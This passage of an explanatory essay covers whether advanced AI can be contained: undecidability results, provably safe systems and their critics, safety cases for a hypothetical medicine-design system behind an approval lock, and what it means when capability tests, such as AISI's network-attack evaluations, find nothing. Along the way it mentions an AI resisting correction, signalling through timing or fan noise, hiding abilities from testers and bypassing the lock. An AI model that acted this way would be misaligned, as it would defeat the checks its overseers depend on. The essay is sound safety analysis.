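The company doesn't have to solve the problem about primes. It can simply refuse the instruction.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Their theorem rules out a test that correctly sorts every program as harmful or harmless, but it allows a cautious test that approves only programs it can show are safe. Such a test must reject some harmless programs, because otherwise it would sort every program correctly. The theorem doesn't establish how many harmless programs the test must reject, or whether they would be useful.

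Designers can also build systems that are easy to check. Suppose the medicine system's answers pass through a small filter, which forwards a whole number from 1 to 1,024 and deletes anything else. Engineers could prove that the filter works without predicting which number the system will send, which might be impossible. The proof would hold however complicated the system behind the filter was.

Real computers, unlike Turing's, have limited memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A program with 1,000 bytes of memory has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible states. If it takes more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself for ever. Nobody could wait that long, so this exception to the theorem has no practical value.

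Even very small programs can be hard to predict, as Alfonseca and colleagues show with "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. The one with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When their paper appeared, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases. So people can solve the particular cases they care about even if a problem is undecidable in general, though these cases took decades and the machines were tiny.

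Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think such verification wouldn't help with a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. They note that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and are rightly confident that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They say computability theory can't answer whether similar confidence could ever be reasonable for a superintelligence.

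### Broader claims that control is impossible

Yampolskiy claims more broadly that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method, including shaping its goals. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending years on it, and that no one has done this for AI control. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concedes that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

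Yampolskiy thinks the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Requiring perfect safety is too strict a standard to guide a decision. A design with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe is far better than one with a 10 per cent chance, though neither is perfectly safe. The lack of a proof that control is possible also does not prove that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

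Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to make sure it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. She gives five reasons why this is unattainable. One is the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, and the others vary in strength:

- Some orders contradict themselves. An AI that receives the order "Disobey this order" can neither obey nor disobey it. But this is a problem with one odd order, and the AI could reject it and still follow sensible ones.
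- People can't reduce morality to a complete set of rules. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to define harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues assumed away.
- An AI may resist correction if this helps it reach its goal. That is a reason to expect trouble from some designs, but it doesn't show that every design would fail.
- By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that wants to build a more powerful successor therefore can't prove in general that the successor's reasoning is sound. It could still prove something narrower, such as that the successor never writes to a certain part of memory.

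The first half of Haider's definition requires more than confinement does. A prison governor can know that an inmate will stay inside the wall without being able to predict what he'll do there. Her practical conclusion is more moderate than her title. She recommends accepting a small chance of error, monitoring systems while they run and keeping people involved in decisions.

### Systems that carry their own proof

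In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) draw the opposite lesson from mathematics, arguing that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do.

The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker for standard mathematics is only 300 lines long. An AI could write both a program and its proof, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI, provided that they kept control of the specification and the AI had no part in writing the checker. No program, even a harmless one, would run without a valid proof, so the undecidability theorem doesn't rule out this test.

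The programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Other software would study a trained network, work out the method it had learned and rewrite that method as code. In the later talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software did this for a network that had learned to add. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. A method for designing medicines would be far harder to extract, and nobody knows whether it could be rewritten as code that people or machines could verify.

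Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that provable safety is the only safe path. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property cannot be proved, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

The theorem guarantees only that, if there is no proof, the property fails in some situation that the axioms allow, and that situation may be one that can't occur in reality. An engineer who leaves the thickness of a wall out of her description can't prove that the wall will hold, however thick it is. A false description is more dangerous than an incomplete one, because if she describes a cracked wall as solid, she can prove that it will hold even if it won't.

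Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, illustrates this objection with the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. They had no proof that the lander would survive the descent, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

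Proofs about living things are further away. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the biology needed for such proofs is wildly beyond the state of the art. He supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

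A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he was attacking a straw man. Supporters of the approach had proposed narrower guarantees, for example that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a human body. Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusions. He argued that people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and that AI will get much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help find proofs, but somebody would still have to measure the world and describe it correctly.

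For the medicine company, the narrow guarantees are the useful ones:

| Statement to prove | What the proof has to describe | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filter forwards only numbers from 1 to 1,024 | The filter's code | The system signals through the timing of its answers or the noise of its fan |
| Nobody can log in without the password | The login software | Someone steals or guesses the password |
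| The synthesiser makes nothing on a list of known poisons | The list and the software that checks it | The system designs a new poison |
| No molecule the system proposes will harm a patient | The human body | Nobody has an adequate description to start from |

The password is a weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". A proof that the missiles could be launched only with the correct code would have been valid throughout, even though the code was easy to guess.

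### Safety cases

Engineers in most industries rely on evidence that falls short of proof, and they often organise it in a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety policies.

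In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims used in safety cases. A capability-limited claim is that a system is safe because there is something it can't do. Some of these claims are control-based and depend on outside restrictions, such as a missing network connection or a short list of permitted tools. Others are intrinsic and depend on the model itself, for example on its lack of some knowledge or its trained refusal to act.

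One of their examples is a system that "cannot initiate tasks or alter parameters without explicit human instruction". They class this as intrinsic, but add that a refusal is control-based if software around the model enforces it. A claim about Schulman's leash would therefore have to be intrinsic, since only the model's training holds the leash in place, while a claim about the medicine company's lock has to be control-based.

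Suppose the company claims that its system can't order materials or start a synthesis unless the approver has entered a code for that action. A convincing case would have to support at least five smaller claims:

1. Every route to the suppliers and the laboratory equipment passes through the lock. Engineers would inspect the wiring and the network, and outside testers would look for routes they had missed. In the misconfigured tests of 2026, a claim of this kind was false.
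2. The lock opens only for a valid code, and only for the action the approver has seen. The lock is a small program, so engineers might be able to prove this.
3. The system can't obtain a code in any other way. Testers would try to steal one, guess one, reuse an old one and trick the staff into revealing one.
4. The approver understands what she approves. The company could mix fake dangerous requests with the real ones and count how many she refuses.
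5. The first four claims remain true. The company would keep records of every action and code, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the equipment or the staff.

The first two claims are mainly about ordinary engineering, and the company can support them without understanding how the AI thinks. This is an advantage of capability control over a claim that the system has good motives. The fourth claim is likely to be the weakest, because only 13.6 per cent of testers refused in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. If the company's approver did no better, the company could still show that the system never acts without her code, but this would no longer be a good reason to call the system safe.

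Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

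Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers depend so heavily on tests because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft to a specification. The medicine company can design the lock as carefully as an aircraft part, but it can learn whether the system can get past the lock only by testing the system.

### When a test finds nothing

If testers give the system 300 chances to bypass the lock and it never succeeds, they can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success is below about 1 per cent per attempt. That is weak assurance for a system that can try 1,000 times a day. The company would need about three million failed attempts to show, with the same confidence, that the chance is below one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the system tries as hard in the test as it would in use and has the same opportunities.

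A 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview shows how a test can fail to reveal an ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model two simulated networks to attack. The first attack had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, more than any earlier model, though the network had no active defenders. The model didn't complete the second attack, on a network called Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery.

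This result would have been poor evidence in a safety case that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, because, as DIGIT reported, the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation. AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. It also found that models kept making progress when it let them process more text, up to the largest amount it tested, so a model might fail only because it reached the text limit.

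In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model and found that it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the first network in 6 of 10 (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The two versions differ, so the earlier one may have been unable to complete Cooling Tower. But a company that had relied on the April result would have had to withdraw its claim within weeks.

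A test that finds nothing is some evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that "Absence of evidence of risk isn't evidence of its absence" is therefore too strong. Suppose the medicine company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its system can bypass the lock. If a test would expose a capable system 90 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the test would expose it only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because most systems get stuck at an earlier stage, the chance falls only to 47 per cent.

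The company can make its tests more revealing by helping the system. Testers could give it the manual for the lock, let it work for much longer than usual, and move it past any earlier stage where it got stuck. They could also train a copy specifically to break the lock, which would help expose a system that was hiding its ability. If the system still failed with this help, the company would have much better evidence for its claim, but only for that version of the system and that lock.
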